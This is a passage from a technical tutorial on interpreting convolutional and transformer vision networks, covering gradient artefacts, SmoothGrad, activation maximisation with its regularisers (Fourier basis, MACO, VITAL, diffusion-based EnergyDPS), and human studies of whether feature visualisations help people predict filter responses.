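Averaging the gradients from unshifted copies of the photograph cannot remove the checkerboard, because the filter's windows fall in the same places in every copy. Shifting the copies would work better. If one shifts the photograph by a pixel, computes the gradient and shifts the gradient back, a row of 1 2 1 2 becomes 2 1 2 1, and the average of the two rows is 1.5 everywhere.

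SmoothGrad is much slower than the plain gradient. For 100 images on a ResNet-50, Muzellec and colleagues needed 46.6 seconds with SmoothGrad and 0.78 seconds with the plain gradient. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) adds that SmoothGrad's result is slightly less precise about the photograph itself, because it describes a neighbourhood of similar images.

The noise can also push pixels outside the valid colour range. If pixels range from 0 to 1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 raises a pixel of value 0.95 above the maximum in 40% of the copies. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes much of the noise that remains after smoothing to such samples. It reports them in almost every SmoothGrad map, where they make up as much as 12.6% of the samples.

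A cheaper remedy is to filter out the high frequencies. Muzellec and colleagues chose a cut-off for each network and method that gave the best score on a set of ImageNet photographs, then tested it on 1,280 others. The score, called faithfulness, combines two tests. One adds pixels to a blank image, starting with those that rank highest in the map, and the other removes them from the photograph in the same order. Faithfulness is the class probability in the first test minus that in the second, so higher is better. The results for ResNet-50 were:

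| Method | Faithfulness, unfiltered | Faithfulness, filtered | Seconds per 100 images, unfiltered | Seconds per 100 images, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Gradient times input | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.31 | 0.35 | 8.25 | 7.05 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 | 0.37 | 46.6 | 48.3 |

The best of the methods that alter the photograph scored 0.41 but took 626 seconds. Filtering therefore brings the gradient's score much closer to theirs and adds almost no computing time.

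The gain depends on the measure and the model. Muzellec and colleagues had tuned the cut-off for faithfulness. On a second measure, which compares the map with the effect of removing random sets of pixels, filtering lowered the gradient's score from 0.40 to 0.39. They explain this by showing that the second measure gives fine-grained maps higher scores even when the maps are random. When they replaced removed pixels with noise instead of zeros, SmoothGrad's gain in faithfulness shrank from 0.14 to 0.03, but the plain gradient still improved from 0.17 to 0.28. For a vision transformer, filtering raised the score only from 0.09 to 0.10.

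The lost detail is a more serious problem for someone studying a filter. The best cut-off for gradient times input was 10 waves across the image, so the finest remaining pattern repeats every 22 pixels. Such a map can show where the evidence lies, but not the edges or textures that the filter detects. It may also keep some patterns caused by the network's layout. The cut-off removes a grid that repeats every two pixels but keeps one that repeats every 32 pixels, which five layers with a stride of 2 could produce.

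Blurring has the same trade-off. Zhang and Günther's maps kept their fine grain with little blur and highlighted almost the entire face with the strongest blur.

### Remedies that change the network

Making the filter width divisible by the stride evens out the overlap, but the network must be retrained with new filters. The weights can still bring the grid back, as the filter (3, 1, 1, 1) shows.

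For networks that generate images, Odena and colleagues prefer enlarging the image by repeating each pixel and then applying an ordinary convolution. If a network uses a convolution with a stride of 1 followed by average pooling, its backward pass does the same, apart from a constant factor, because average pooling spreads each signal evenly over its window. With 2×2 windows, the convolution computes about four times as many responses as it would with a stride of 2. Accuracy may also suffer. *Frequency Pooling* (2021) cites evidence that max pooling and strided convolutions give more accurate classifiers, while average pooling causes less aliasing.

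Anti-aliased pooling is meant to combine these advantages. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (2019) splits max pooling into two steps, taking the maximum at every position and then keeping only some of the results, and adds a blur between them. With a blur of (1, 2, 1)/4 and a stride of 2, the backward signal reaches every interior position with the same total weight of 1/2, for the same reason that the filter (1, 2, 1) gave an even gradient. The signal can still jump, because the maximum can still move from one position to another.

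The method was designed to make a network's output more stable when the photograph moves, but it has had limited success. A revised version of *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) reports a much smaller improvement on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. For photographs unlike those in training, a shift of one pixel still changed the top prediction in up to 20% of cases.

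Adding noise to the training images also makes the gradient less grainy. Smilkov and colleagues got their cleanest maps by combining this with SmoothGrad, although they judged the maps by eye. Like the other changes to the network, adding training noise requires retraining, which produces different filters, so it cannot give a clearer picture of a filter in an existing network.

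## Optimising an image to excite one filter

The gradient, the deconvnet and guided backpropagation all explain a filter's response to one existing photograph. Activation maximisation uses the same input gradient to build a new image. It starts from noise or a blank image, changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the response, and repeats this step hundreds of times, recomputing the gradient each time. The resulting optimised image is meant to show which of all possible images would excite the filter most.

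### Repeated gradient steps

Each step is

x ← x + η × ∂o/∂x,

where o is the chosen response and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The weights stay fixed throughout, and only the image changes.

The five-pixel image (1, 2, 0, 1, 3) had the gradient (2, −1, −2, 1, 0) and a response of 1. With η = 0.1, the first steps give:

| | Image | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 2, 0, 1, 3 | 1 |
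| After 1 step | 1.2, 1.9, −0.2, 1.1, 3 | 2 |
| After 5 steps | 2, 1.5, −1, 1.5, 3 | 6 |
| After 15 steps | 4, 1.5, −3, 1.5, 3 | 14 |

The first step raises the response by 1, which is η times the sum of the squared gradient values (4 + 1 + 4 + 1). After five steps, the second response of the first filter has fallen to 0, so its ReLU no longer passes any gradient. The gradient becomes (2, 0, −2, 0, 0), and each further step adds 0.8 to the response.

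The response would rise forever, because making the first pixel brighter and the third darker always increases it. The search therefore needs a limit on the norm of the image, the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values. If the program rescales the image to its original norm of 3.87 after every step, the image approaches (2.74, 0, −2.74, 0, 0), with a response of about 11.

A different starting image can lead to a different result. If only the third pixel is bright at the start, the search ends at (0, 0, 2.74, 0, −2.74), with a response of only 5.5. This image is a local maximum because no small change that keeps the norm would raise the response. A program that stops there would not detect that a better image exists.

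### Choosing what to maximise

The target determines the signal that starts the backward pass:

| Target | Quantity to maximise | Starting signal |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Response at one position | 1 at that unit |
| Channel | Sum of one feature map | 1 at every unit in the map |
| Several channels | Weighted sum of their maps | Each channel's weight, at all its units |
| Whole layer | Sum of all squared responses | Twice each response |
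| Class | Score before the softmax | 1 at that score |

Optimising an image for a single unit produces one copy of the pattern, inside the unit's receptive field, whereas optimising for a channel usually fills the image with copies, because every position in the channel's map adds its own. Optimising for a weighted sum of channels can show how they combine. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, added a channel for black and white to a channel for mosaics and got a black and white mosaic.

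"Feature Visualization" (Olah et al., 2017) reports that, when optimising an image to excite a class, maximising the raw score gave better pictures than maximising the probability. The usual explanation is that the probability can be raised by lowering the other classes' scores, but the paper suggests that the softmax may simply be hard to optimise through.

### The first optimised images

*Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) introduced activation maximisation, which searches for the image of fixed norm that produces the highest response in a unit. For a first-layer unit, that image is proportional to the filter itself, so the method extends to deeper layers the practice of displaying first-layer weights as images.

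Their networks were small, not convolutional, and trained without labels on 28×28 handwritten digits or 12×12 patches of natural photographs. Each search started from random pixels. After every step, the program rescaled the image to the average norm of the training examples, and it stopped when the response barely rose. Pixel values could leave the valid range, since forcing the digit images to stay between 0 and 1 gave worse results.

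"Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network" reports running the search from nine random starts per unit. Most starts led to roughly the same pattern, with similar maximum responses. Each unit's pattern was also tested on the other units, and it mostly excited only the unit it was optimised for. These results weaken Zeiler and Fergus's objection that the method needs a carefully chosen start, but only for networks with three hidden layers and tiny images. For a unit with two separate maxima, such as the one in the five-pixel example, the pattern found would still depend on the start.

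Simonyan and colleagues applied the method to a network trained on ImageNet. Labels made the choice of target easy, because each output unit already belonged to a known class. Instead of fixing the norm, they subtracted a penalty and maximised

S(x) − λ‖x‖²,

where S is the class score and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient of the penalty is 2λx, so every step also shrinks each pixel by the same percentage. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.5, the shrinkage is 10%.

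The optimisation started from an image of zeros, and the average training image was added at the end. Starting from zeros works only because the network has biases. The five-pixel example has none, so an image of zeros makes every response 0, every ReLU blocks the signal, and the gradient is zero. The images optimised for each class contained recognisable parts of the object, and a single image often combined several aspects of its appearance.

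*Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015) presented DeepDream, which often starts from a photograph. The user need not choose a feature to amplify, according to a passage from the post reprinted in *Google Builds "Hallucinating" Neural Network* (2015). The target is the whole layer, as in the table above, so the strongest responses get the strongest signals, and a faint resemblance to a dog can grow into a dog. In the five-pixel example, the first layer's responses after the ReLU are (1, 1, 0), the starting signal is (2, 2, 0) and the gradient is (2, 2, −2, −2, 0). One step with η = 0.1 raises both active responses from 1 to 1.4, while the third stays blocked.

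Olah and his co-authors then used the method on every channel of InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet. Google Research's summary of their article, *Feature Visualization* (2017), describes a progression from edges to textures, patterns and parts of objects. Google's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) lists buttons, patches of cloth and buildings as examples of what units in the middle of the network detect.

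Their main argument for optimisation is that it separates what causes a response from what merely accompanies the cause in photographs. If dogs usually stand on grass, the photographs that most excite a dog filter will contain grass, but the gradient adds grass to an image only if grass raises the response. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) cites two findings that weaken this argument: optimised images explain little more than strongly activating photographs do, and convolutional networks process optimised images differently from photographs.

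### Why an unconstrained image looks like noise

Olah and colleagues show that, in a large convolutional network, limiting the image's norm does not stop the search from producing an image full of fine, meaningless patterns that strongly excite the unit. Changing the learning rate does not prevent this either. The patterns arise partly because strides and pooling create grids in the gradient, and each optimisation step adds a similar grid to the image.

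The number of pixels also matters. A 224×224 colour image has 150,528 values. If the gradient has an average absolute value of 0.01, changing every value by 0.01 in the right direction raises the response by about 15, as long as the ReLU masks stay the same. The search can therefore raise the response a lot with a pattern too faint to see. Adversarial images, such as the panda that VGG-16 labelled "busby", rely on the same effect.

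An unrecognisable image that strongly excites the filter is still a correct solution to the optimisation problem. To get a recognisable picture, researchers have to restrict the search to more natural images, so part of what the picture shows comes from the restriction.

### Penalties on fine detail

One restriction is a penalty on total variation, the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. Fine stripes with the values 1 0 1 0 1 0 have a total variation of 5. A single edge, 1 1 1 0 0 0, has the same norm but a total variation of only 1.

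Suppose a unit responds with 6 to the stripes and 3 to the edge. Without a penalty, the stripes score higher. If the program subtracts the total variation, which is 5 for the stripes and 1 for the edge, the scores become 1 and 2, so the optimised image shows an edge although the unit responds more strongly to stripes. The edge scores higher whenever the penalty's weight λ exceeds 0.75.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a formula for the influence of such a penalty. The image that maximises s(x) − λR(x), where s is the response and R the penalty, is also the most probable image under a distribution proportional to

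exp(s(x)) × exp(−λR(x)).

The second factor represents an assumption about what images look like and does not depend on the filter. With λ = 1, it is e⁴ (about 55) times larger for the edge than for the stripes, while the filter's factor is only e³ (about 20) times larger for the stripes than for the edge.

Blurring the image after each step has a similar effect. A blur of (1, 2, 1)/4 turns the interior of the stripes into an even 0.5 and only softens the edge. Olah and colleagues credit the total variation penalty to Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015) and blurring to Nguyen and colleagues (2015), and point out that both also suppress real edges. A bilateral filter, which Tyka used in 2016, reduces this loss by blurring less across strong edges. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) combined several such restrictions to make clearer pictures for every layer.

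The norm penalty affects the pattern less than a total variation penalty or a blur does, because it treats fine and coarse patterns of equal norm alike. It mainly determines the image's contrast. Smoothness is weak evidence about a filter if a total variation penalty or a blur could have produced it.

### Shifting and rotating the image

Random transformations also restrict the search. Before each step, the program slightly shifts, scales or rotates the image, computes the gradient and backpropagates it through the transformation. A pattern grows only if it raises the response under most of these transformations. The shifts also average out the grid pattern caused by the network's strides.

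For most of their pictures, Olah and colleagues ran 2,560 steps with a learning rate of 0.05 and Adam, an optimiser that adapts the size of each value's step. At every step, the program:

1. padded the image by 16 pixels;
2. shifted it by up to 16 pixels;
3. scaled it by a random factor between 0.95 and 1.05;
4. rotated it by up to 5° either way;
5. shifted it again by up to 8 pixels;
6. cropped off the padding.

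These transformations assume that a filter's preferred pattern still excites it after a small movement. This is a mild assumption for a whole channel, since moving the image mostly moves the responses within the map. It matters more for a single unit, because the shifts smear its pattern. Rotation also affects fine detail unevenly, since a rotation of 5° about the centre moves a point 100 pixels away by almost 9 pixels but leaves the centre where it is. If a filter responds only to an exact fine texture, its optimised image may therefore show a coarser one, especially near the edges.

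### Optimising in a Fourier basis

Olah and his co-authors optimised the image's Fourier coefficients instead of its pixels, scaling them so that all frequencies have equal energy in typical images. This changes the path of the optimisation without adding a penalty.

Two pixels are enough to show how. Let u be the brightness they share, which is the coarse wave, and let v be the difference between them, which is the fine wave. Give the coarse wave three times the scale:

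x₁ = 3u + v and x₂ = 3u − v.

Suppose the gradient at the pixels is (3, −1). An ordinary step brightens the first pixel and darkens the second. The gradient for u is 3×3 + 3×(−1) = 6, and the gradient for v is 3 − (−1) = 4. Changing u by 6η and v by 4η changes the pixels by (22η, 14η), so this step brightens both.

The second step still raises the response, because 3×22 − 1×14 = 52 is positive. Over the same distance in pixels, it raises the response by about 2, compared with 3.2 for the ordinary step. The steepest direction depends on how one measures distance, and the new measure counts changes in fine patterns as larger.

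In general, let x = Az, where z holds the wave strengths and A is an invertible matrix. If g is the gradient at the pixels, the gradient for z is Aᵀg, and a step in z changes the image by

ηAAᵀg.

This is zero only where g is zero. An image where no small change helps in one basis is therefore also one where no small change helps in the other, so the set of optima stays the same. (A limit on the norm has to apply to the pixels in both cases. If it applied to z, it would be a different constraint with different optima.)

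Scaling each wave in the image by its typical strength in photographs changes which optimum the search reaches, and how soon. That strength falls roughly in inverse proportion to frequency, so with plain gradient steps, a wave ten times finer grows about a hundred times more slowly for the same gradient. With Adam, which evens out the step sizes, it grows about ten times more slowly.

Colours need separate treatment, because the red, green and blue values of a photograph tend to rise and fall together. Olah and colleagues measured these correlations in the training images and changed the colour basis to remove them. The optimised image therefore also reflects the typical colours of the training set.

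In theory, using the Fourier basis does not change which image excites the filter most. But Olah and colleagues found that the response was still rising however many steps they added, so the picture shows only how far the search had got when it stopped. They could not tell whether the Fourier basis only speeds up the search or also steers it towards different optima. With all other restrictions off, it did seem to reduce the fine patterns. The coarse structure of the picture may therefore depend partly on the order in which the search tries waves.

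### Learned image generators

A stronger restriction on the image uses a second network, the generator G, trained to turn a short list of numbers z into a realistic image. The search changes z to maximise o(G(z)), the filter's response to the generated image. The gradient passes back through the studied network to the pixels and then through G to z.

Nguyen and colleagues used such a generator in 2016, and their pictures looked far more like photographs than earlier ones. But the search can find only images that the generator can make. If a filter responds to a windscreen and the generator has learned to make whole cars, the picture will show a car. The generator adds the wheels and the road, and a viewer can't tell from the picture alone which parts it added.

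Olah and colleagues place the methods on a scale from unrestricted search, which produces adversarial patterns, to choosing photographs from a collection, which brings back surroundings such as grass. A generator is close to the photograph end and, of all these methods, leaves the most room for detail unrelated to the filter.

### Why newer networks are harder

The settings that worked for InceptionV1 gave poor results for many later networks. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, report that the Fourier method fails on modern networks no matter how many transformations they add. They optimised ten images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes on a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and lets them exchange information. On average, the optimised images had far more energy in the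 high frequencies than photographs do. This problem did not appear with older networks such as VGG.

They suggest that in very deep networks the larger scale of the coarse waves no longer suppresses the fine ones. The unstable gradients of these networks may also contribute, since successive steps can push the image in unrelated directions. They tested neither explanation.

Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) extended the method to transformers in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*. They optimised images for 1,000 steps in a Fourier basis on three convolutional networks and the transformer ViT-B/16. A transformer has no filters in its intermediate layers, but it represents each image patch by a list of numbers, so they treated one position in that list as a channel and combined its values over all the patches.

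The transformer's class images were more diffuse than those of the convolutional networks and had less clear outlines. Images for its first two layers showed fine dots and stripes, and by the fifth layer the structures were larger and more complex. Zhu and Cangelosi attribute the differences to attention, which connects distant patches. But they judged the images by eye and used only the basic Fourier method to suppress high frequencies, so some of the fine dots could come from the optimisation rather than the network.

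### Fixing the strength of every wave

Fel and colleagues' method, MACO, removes the excess of high frequencies by not letting the search change the strength of any wave. It sets each wave's magnitude r to the average over ImageNet photographs and optimises only the phase φ, the wave's position:

x = F⁻¹(r e^{iφ}),

where F⁻¹ turns the waves back into pixels. The choice of phase fits the earlier observation that an image with the right phases and random magnitudes still has recognisable edges. Because the magnitudes determine the norm of an image, MACO also fixes the norm, as Erhan and colleagues did.

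The search uses 256 steps and two transformations, random crops and added noise. MACO also averages the pixel gradients from all the steps, similar to SmoothGrad, and makes areas with small gradients transparent.

Fel and colleagues compared 500 class images per method. One measure is the distance from photographs of the class in the network's intermediate responses. Another, FID, compares the whole set of pictures with a set of photographs. Lower is better for both:

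| Network | Measure | Optimising pixels | Fourier method | MACO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNetV2 | Distance | 1,933 | 1,837 | 1,248 |
| ResNetV2 | FID | 346 | 318 | 313 |
| ViT | Distance | 1,920 | 1,817 | 1,097 |
| ViT | FID | 269 | 258 | 242 |

Six other classifiers recognised the intended class in 82% to 97% of MACO's pictures from ResNetV2, but in only 20% to 64% of those from the Fourier method. MACO's pictures also helped the 174 participants in a study predict responses better than pictures from older methods did.

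The gain in FID is small, and a further test shows that the fixed magnitudes alone explain little of it. Fel and colleagues removed parts of each method in turn on the transformer FlexiViT:

| Version | Distance | FID | Class score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 572 | 211 | 5.1 |
| Without transparency | 618 | 208 | 5.1 |
| Also without crops | 680 | 299 | 8.2 |
| Also without noise | 707 | 325 | 11.7 |
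| Fourier method | 673 | 259 | 3.2 |
| Fourier method without transformations | 736 | 313 | 12.4 |

With no transformations, MACO has a slightly smaller distance than the Fourier method but a worse FID. Its advantage appears only when it is combined with the crops and noise. The table also shows that making the pictures look natural lowers the class score, with the full version of MACO reaching less than half the score of the version without crops and noise.

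Every MACO picture has the same magnitudes, whichever filter it represents. A photograph of a striped shirt has unusually strong waves at the frequency of the stripes, but MACO cannot strengthen those waves for a filter that detects stripes. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an informative picture may need to depart from the frequencies of natural images, for example to reveal that a network relies on an unnatural cue.

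### Matching the responses to photographs

*VITAL* optimises an image so that its responses in selected layers have the same distribution as those of reference images, instead of maximising a response. The references are random photographs of the class when visualising a class, and the image patches that most excite the unit's channel when visualising a unit inside the network.

The comparison sorts the responses in each channel. Suppose four positions of a channel have the values (5, 1, 4, 2) in the new image and 0, 0, 1 and 3 in the reference photographs. The largest value should become 3, the second largest 1 and the other two 0, so the target is (3, 0, 1, 0). The error is the average squared difference, (4 + 1 + 9 + 4)/4 = 4.5, and its gradient is used to change the image. The new image had two strong responses where the photographs have one, so this step weakens the repeated patterns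 that other methods produce. Sorting ignores position, so the pattern can still appear anywhere in the image.

For units inside the network, each response is also weighted by its relevance to the chosen unit, which is mostly computed with layer-wise relevance propagation instead of guided backpropagation.

The table gives the share of class images that two models assigned to the right class. One is the network itself, and the other is CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text:

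| Network | Judge | Fourier method | MACO | *VITAL* | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Itself | 21% | 29% | 99.9% | |
| ResNet-50 | CLIP | 7% | 13% | 67% | 69% |
| ViT-L-16 | Itself | 25% | 44% | 99.8% | |
| ViT-L-16 | CLIP | 2% | 4% | 68% | 65% |

The optimisation raised the score of the correct class, but the network still assigned most of the Fourier and MACO pictures to the wrong class, because a picture can raise the scores of other classes even more. *VITAL* also reports FID, but with features from another network, so its values are not comparable with MACO's. In a study with 58 participants, the *VITAL* pictures were easier to recognise.

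These results need caution because the reference photographs strongly influence the image. The objective has no term for the class score, and the class affects the image mainly through the choice of photographs. CLIP should classify an image as a zebra if it was optimised to produce network responses similar to those for zebra photographs, but the image may also keep whatever else those photographs share. The relevance weights tie the image more closely to a unit, but they depend on a backward rule that can itself lose information about the unit.

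A class image takes about 40 seconds, compared with 23 to 28 for MACO. An image of an inner unit takes two to three minutes.

### A range of images instead of one maximum

Zhou and colleagues object to using the image that maximises a unit's activation, because it can be very unlike the images that normally excite the unit. Similarly, when images have many pixels, even the most probable image can be very untypical. If each of 150,528 values varies independently around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the most probable image is all zeros, but almost every random image has a norm close to 388.

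They propose to describe a unit by a distribution of images q. Its average response must reach a chosen level, and among all such distributions it should be the closest to the distribution p of natural images. Closeness means the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution departs from another. The solution is

q(x) ∝ p(x) × exp(βs(x)),

where s is the response and β increases with the required level. They call this a soft constraint, because individual images may fall below the level.

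A small example with β = 1 shows the effect:

| | Image A | Image B | Image C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share among natural images | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| Response | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Share with the soft constraint | 42.6% | 31.5% | 25.9% |
| Share in activation maximisation | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The soft constraint makes images that excite the filter more common but keeps the others. A hard threshold of 1 would remove A completely and give B 90%, so most of the chosen images would barely exceed the threshold.

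Zhou and colleagues draw such images with a diffusion model, which turns noise into a photograph in many small steps. At each step, their program predicts the finished image, computes the gradient of the response at that prediction, backpropagates it through the diffusion model and adds the result to the current image. They call this procedure EnergyDPS.

They tested it on 100 features in a convolutional version of DINOv3, a vision model that learns without labels. These were not single filters. A second network had first rewritten the layer's responses as a larger set of features, of which only a few are active at once, so that each is more likely to represent one thing. The other methods were MACO and DiffExplainer, which searches for a text prompt that makes a diffusion model produce exciting images. Zhou and colleagues tuned all three to similar responses:

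| Method | Average response | QualiCLIP | NRQM | Human rating (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 16.5 | 0.42 | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| DiffExplainer | 15.3 | 0.33 | 6.7 | 2.0 |
| EnergyDPS | 16.2 | 0.58 | 6.8 | 2.9 |

QualiCLIP and NRQM are automatic scores of image quality, where higher is better. The NRQM column is uncertain because the paper's text describes EnergyDPS as comparable to MACO and better than DiffExplainer, but in the figures it is level with DiffExplainer. For the ratings, four people judged how clearly a set of four pictures showed a shared idea, without knowing which method had made the pictures.

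The comparison is fairer because the pictures excite the feature to similar degrees. But the quality scores measure how much a picture looks like a good photograph, and diffusion models are designed to produce such pictures. The scores would be just as high if the model had added a realistic background that has no effect on the feature.

The formula shows the diffusion model's contribution to the image explicitly, as the factor p(x), whereas a total variation penalty leaves its assumption implicit. If two images excite the feature equally, p(x) alone determines which is favoured. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that this factor may favour natural-looking images and miss unnatural patterns that matter to the network. Their method also needs more time and memory than activation maximisation, because generating each image takes many diffusion steps.

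## Whether the pictures help people predict a filter's response

A picture can score well on image quality without helping anyone to understand the filter. A more direct test is to show people the pictures and ask them to predict how the filter will respond to new photographs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines the usefulness of an explanation as

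P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it).

If people correctly predict a filter's response 80% of the time with the pictures and 60% without them, the pictures improve accuracy by 20 percentage points. The measurement without pictures is necessary because people can sometimes guess well without help.

### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested whether people could predict the responses of feature maps in InceptionV1. They made optimised images with the method of Olah and colleagues, targeting a whole channel. In each trial, a participant saw nine reference images that strongly excite a feature map and nine that produce very low responses, and chose which of two new photographs excites the map more. Random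 guesses would be right 50% of the time.

The reference images were either all optimised or all photographs from ImageNet. In a third condition, participants saw no reference images. Borowski and colleagues had intended the photographs as a simple baseline for the optimised images to beat.

The first experiment had ten participants, all familiar with convolutional networks, and covered 45 feature maps. Borowski and colleagues selected 36 of these at random from all nine of the network's main blocks and chose the other nine because they looked easy to interpret. The second experiment had ten experts and 13 lay people, covered 80 randomly selected maps and also varied the number of reference images:

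| Experiment | Reference images | Correct with optimised images | Correct with photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Nine strong, nine weak | 82% | 92% |
| Second | Nine strong, nine weak | 72% | 91% |
| Second | One strong | 64% | 73% |

Without reference images, accuracy was close to 50%. The optimised images therefore helped, but photographs helped more in every comparison. In the first experiment, participants also gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs and were more confident in those answers. The size of the accuracy advantage is less certain, since it was 10 percentage points in the first experiment and 19 in the second.

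Experts did no better than lay people. Participants were only slightly more accurate on the hand-picked feature maps than on the random ones, which suggests that published examples are not much easier to interpret than the rest. But the experiment used nine hand-picked maps and ten participants, so it could have missed a moderate difference.

Results varied widely between feature maps. For one map, four of the ten participants chose correctly with optimised images and nine with photographs. For another, the numbers were reversed. Ten answers per map are too few to say much about a single map, but the second case suggests that an optimised image can sometimes show a pattern that is hard to find in photographs.

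Some participants said they could choose by elimination when one of the two photographs clearly resembled the weak reference images, so a correct answer does not always mean that the participant recognised what excites the filter.

### Causes and correlates

The main advantage that Olah and colleagues claim for optimised images is that they separate causes from correlates, but this could not help participants in the experiments by Borowski and colleagues. If the photographs that most strongly activate a dog filter all contain grass, grass helps a participant choose the right photograph even if the filter ignores it, because the new photograph comes from the same collection. The strong reference images and the right answer all ranked in the top 110 of 50,000 photographs for the feature map.

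Borowski and colleagues anticipate the objection that this favours photographs, and reply that people mainly want to explain how networks respond to natural images. This is a good reason to test predictions on photographs, but a correct prediction does not show that a participant knows which part of the photograph matters.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a second task to test this. They took a photograph that strongly excites a channel of InceptionV1 and made two copies, each partly covered by a plain square of 90×90 pixels. They placed the square where it reduced the channel's response most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy with the higher response. For example, someone who knows that a channel responds to dog faces and not to grass should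 choose the copy in which the dog's face is still visible.

The experiment had five conditions, each with 50 participants recruited online. One group saw no reference images, and the others saw nine images of one of these kinds:

- optimised images
- photographs
- five photographs and four optimised images
- photographs blurred everywhere except at the patch that matters most to the channel.

The mixed condition tested another recommendation of those who use optimised images, which is to look at them together with photographs.

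| Basis for the choice | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No reference images | 60% |
| Optimised images | 67% |
| Any of the other three kinds of reference image | 66% to 67% |
| Simple rule: choose the copy that shows more of the main object | 63% |
| Simple rule: choose the copy whose square hides the less varied area | 63% |

The optimised images were worth 7 points by the definition in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. This was only 4 points more than either simple rule, and neither rule requires knowledge of the channel. The images had no significant advantage over photographs, and combining the two did not help.

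These results count against the claim that optimised images help people understand much better what causes a filter to respond. They are weaker evidence that the images have no advantage at all, because the task may not be sensitive enough to detect one. Even the blurred photographs, which point directly to the important patch, did not raise accuracy above 67%. The two lead experimenters, who had designed the task, did only 1 to 6 points better than the online participants. The margins of error were 3 to 5 points, so the experiment could have missed a small advantage.

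Accuracy tended to be higher when the two squares differed more in their effect on the response. It also varied greatly between channels. Participants did well on one that seemed to respond to yellow and black, but little better than chance on most. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues point out that a square of fixed size can't exactly cover the part of an image that causes the response, so, like Zeiler and Fergus's grey square, it can't isolate a detail such as a dog's eye.

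### Larger and newer networks

Both experiments used InceptionV1, a network from 2014. Larger networks might be easier to interpret, because they have more channels and could use a separate one for each pattern. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested this by repeating the two-photograph task on nine networks. These ranged in size from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Two were trained on 400 million captioned images instead of ImageNet's roughly one million labelled photographs.

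More than 1,900 people took part, and about 30 of them judged each of the 767 channels (or their equivalents in transformers). With photographs as reference images, accuracy was about 80% for every network. None was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, and the most modern designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformers, were harder.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel found optimised images less helpful than photographs for every network on which they tested both, and the optimised images tended to help least for the most accurate classifiers. They made no optimised images for the transformers because they knew of no generally accepted method. A version of ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial images was an exception to the trend. Its optimised images were significantly more helpful than those of every other network except InceptionV1, probably because such training makes the search less likely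 to end in fine, meaningless patterns. Photographs were still far more helpful for this network.

The low scores for optimised images from newer networks don't necessarily mean that their filters are harder to understand, since Olah and colleagues' method often fails on later networks. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel adjusted the number of steps and the strength of the term that makes the images differ, but left the other settings unchanged. Photographs need no such settings, so the results with them are better evidence about the networks, and those results show no benefit from size either.

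### Photographs that excite the filter less

In all these experiments, the two photographs came from opposite ends of the range of responses. Borowski and colleagues chose these extremes to measure how well people could do under the best conditions. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel repeated the test for the ordinary and caption-trained versions of ResNet-50, using less extreme photographs and the same reference images.

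The researchers first moved the test photographs to the 99th percentile of activation. The correct answer still activated the channel more than 99% of photographs do, but accuracy dropped sharply when the reference images were photographs and fell almost to chance when they were optimised images. With reference photographs, accuracy fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. The researchers did not test optimised images at those levels because the scores were already so low.

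A possible explanation is that the channel responds to one kind of content at the very top of its range and to another kind below it, so the reference images would be the wrong guide. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel looked for a separate peak at the top of the distribution of responses but found that it tapered off smoothly. This makes a sudden change of content less likely but does not rule it out, since two kinds of content can produce overlapping ranges of responses.

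The high scores in the easier test therefore show that people can recognise the photographs that produce extreme responses, but give little evidence of whether they can predict ordinary responses. A filter also passes its moderate responses to the next layer, and pictures of its strongest responses do not explain most of the moderate ones.

The tests also do not measure how the network uses a filter's response. A participant could choose correctly every time for a dog-face filter without knowing whether its activity raises the score for "Pomeranian", lowers the score for "cat" or has almost no effect. In Zeiler and Fergus's photograph of a car, for example, lettering excited the strongest feature map, but this does not explain how the network recognised the car.

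### Replacing the participants with a program

Testing every channel of InceptionV1 with human participants would cost about $25,000. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, therefore replaced the participants with DreamSim, a program that estimates how similar two images look to people. For each of the two new photographs, they calculated its average similarity to the strong reference images minus its average similarity to the weak ones. If this difference is d₁ for the photograph that excites the channel more and d₂ for the other, the predicted probability of a correct choice is

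p = 1/(1 + exp(−α(d₁ − d₂))).

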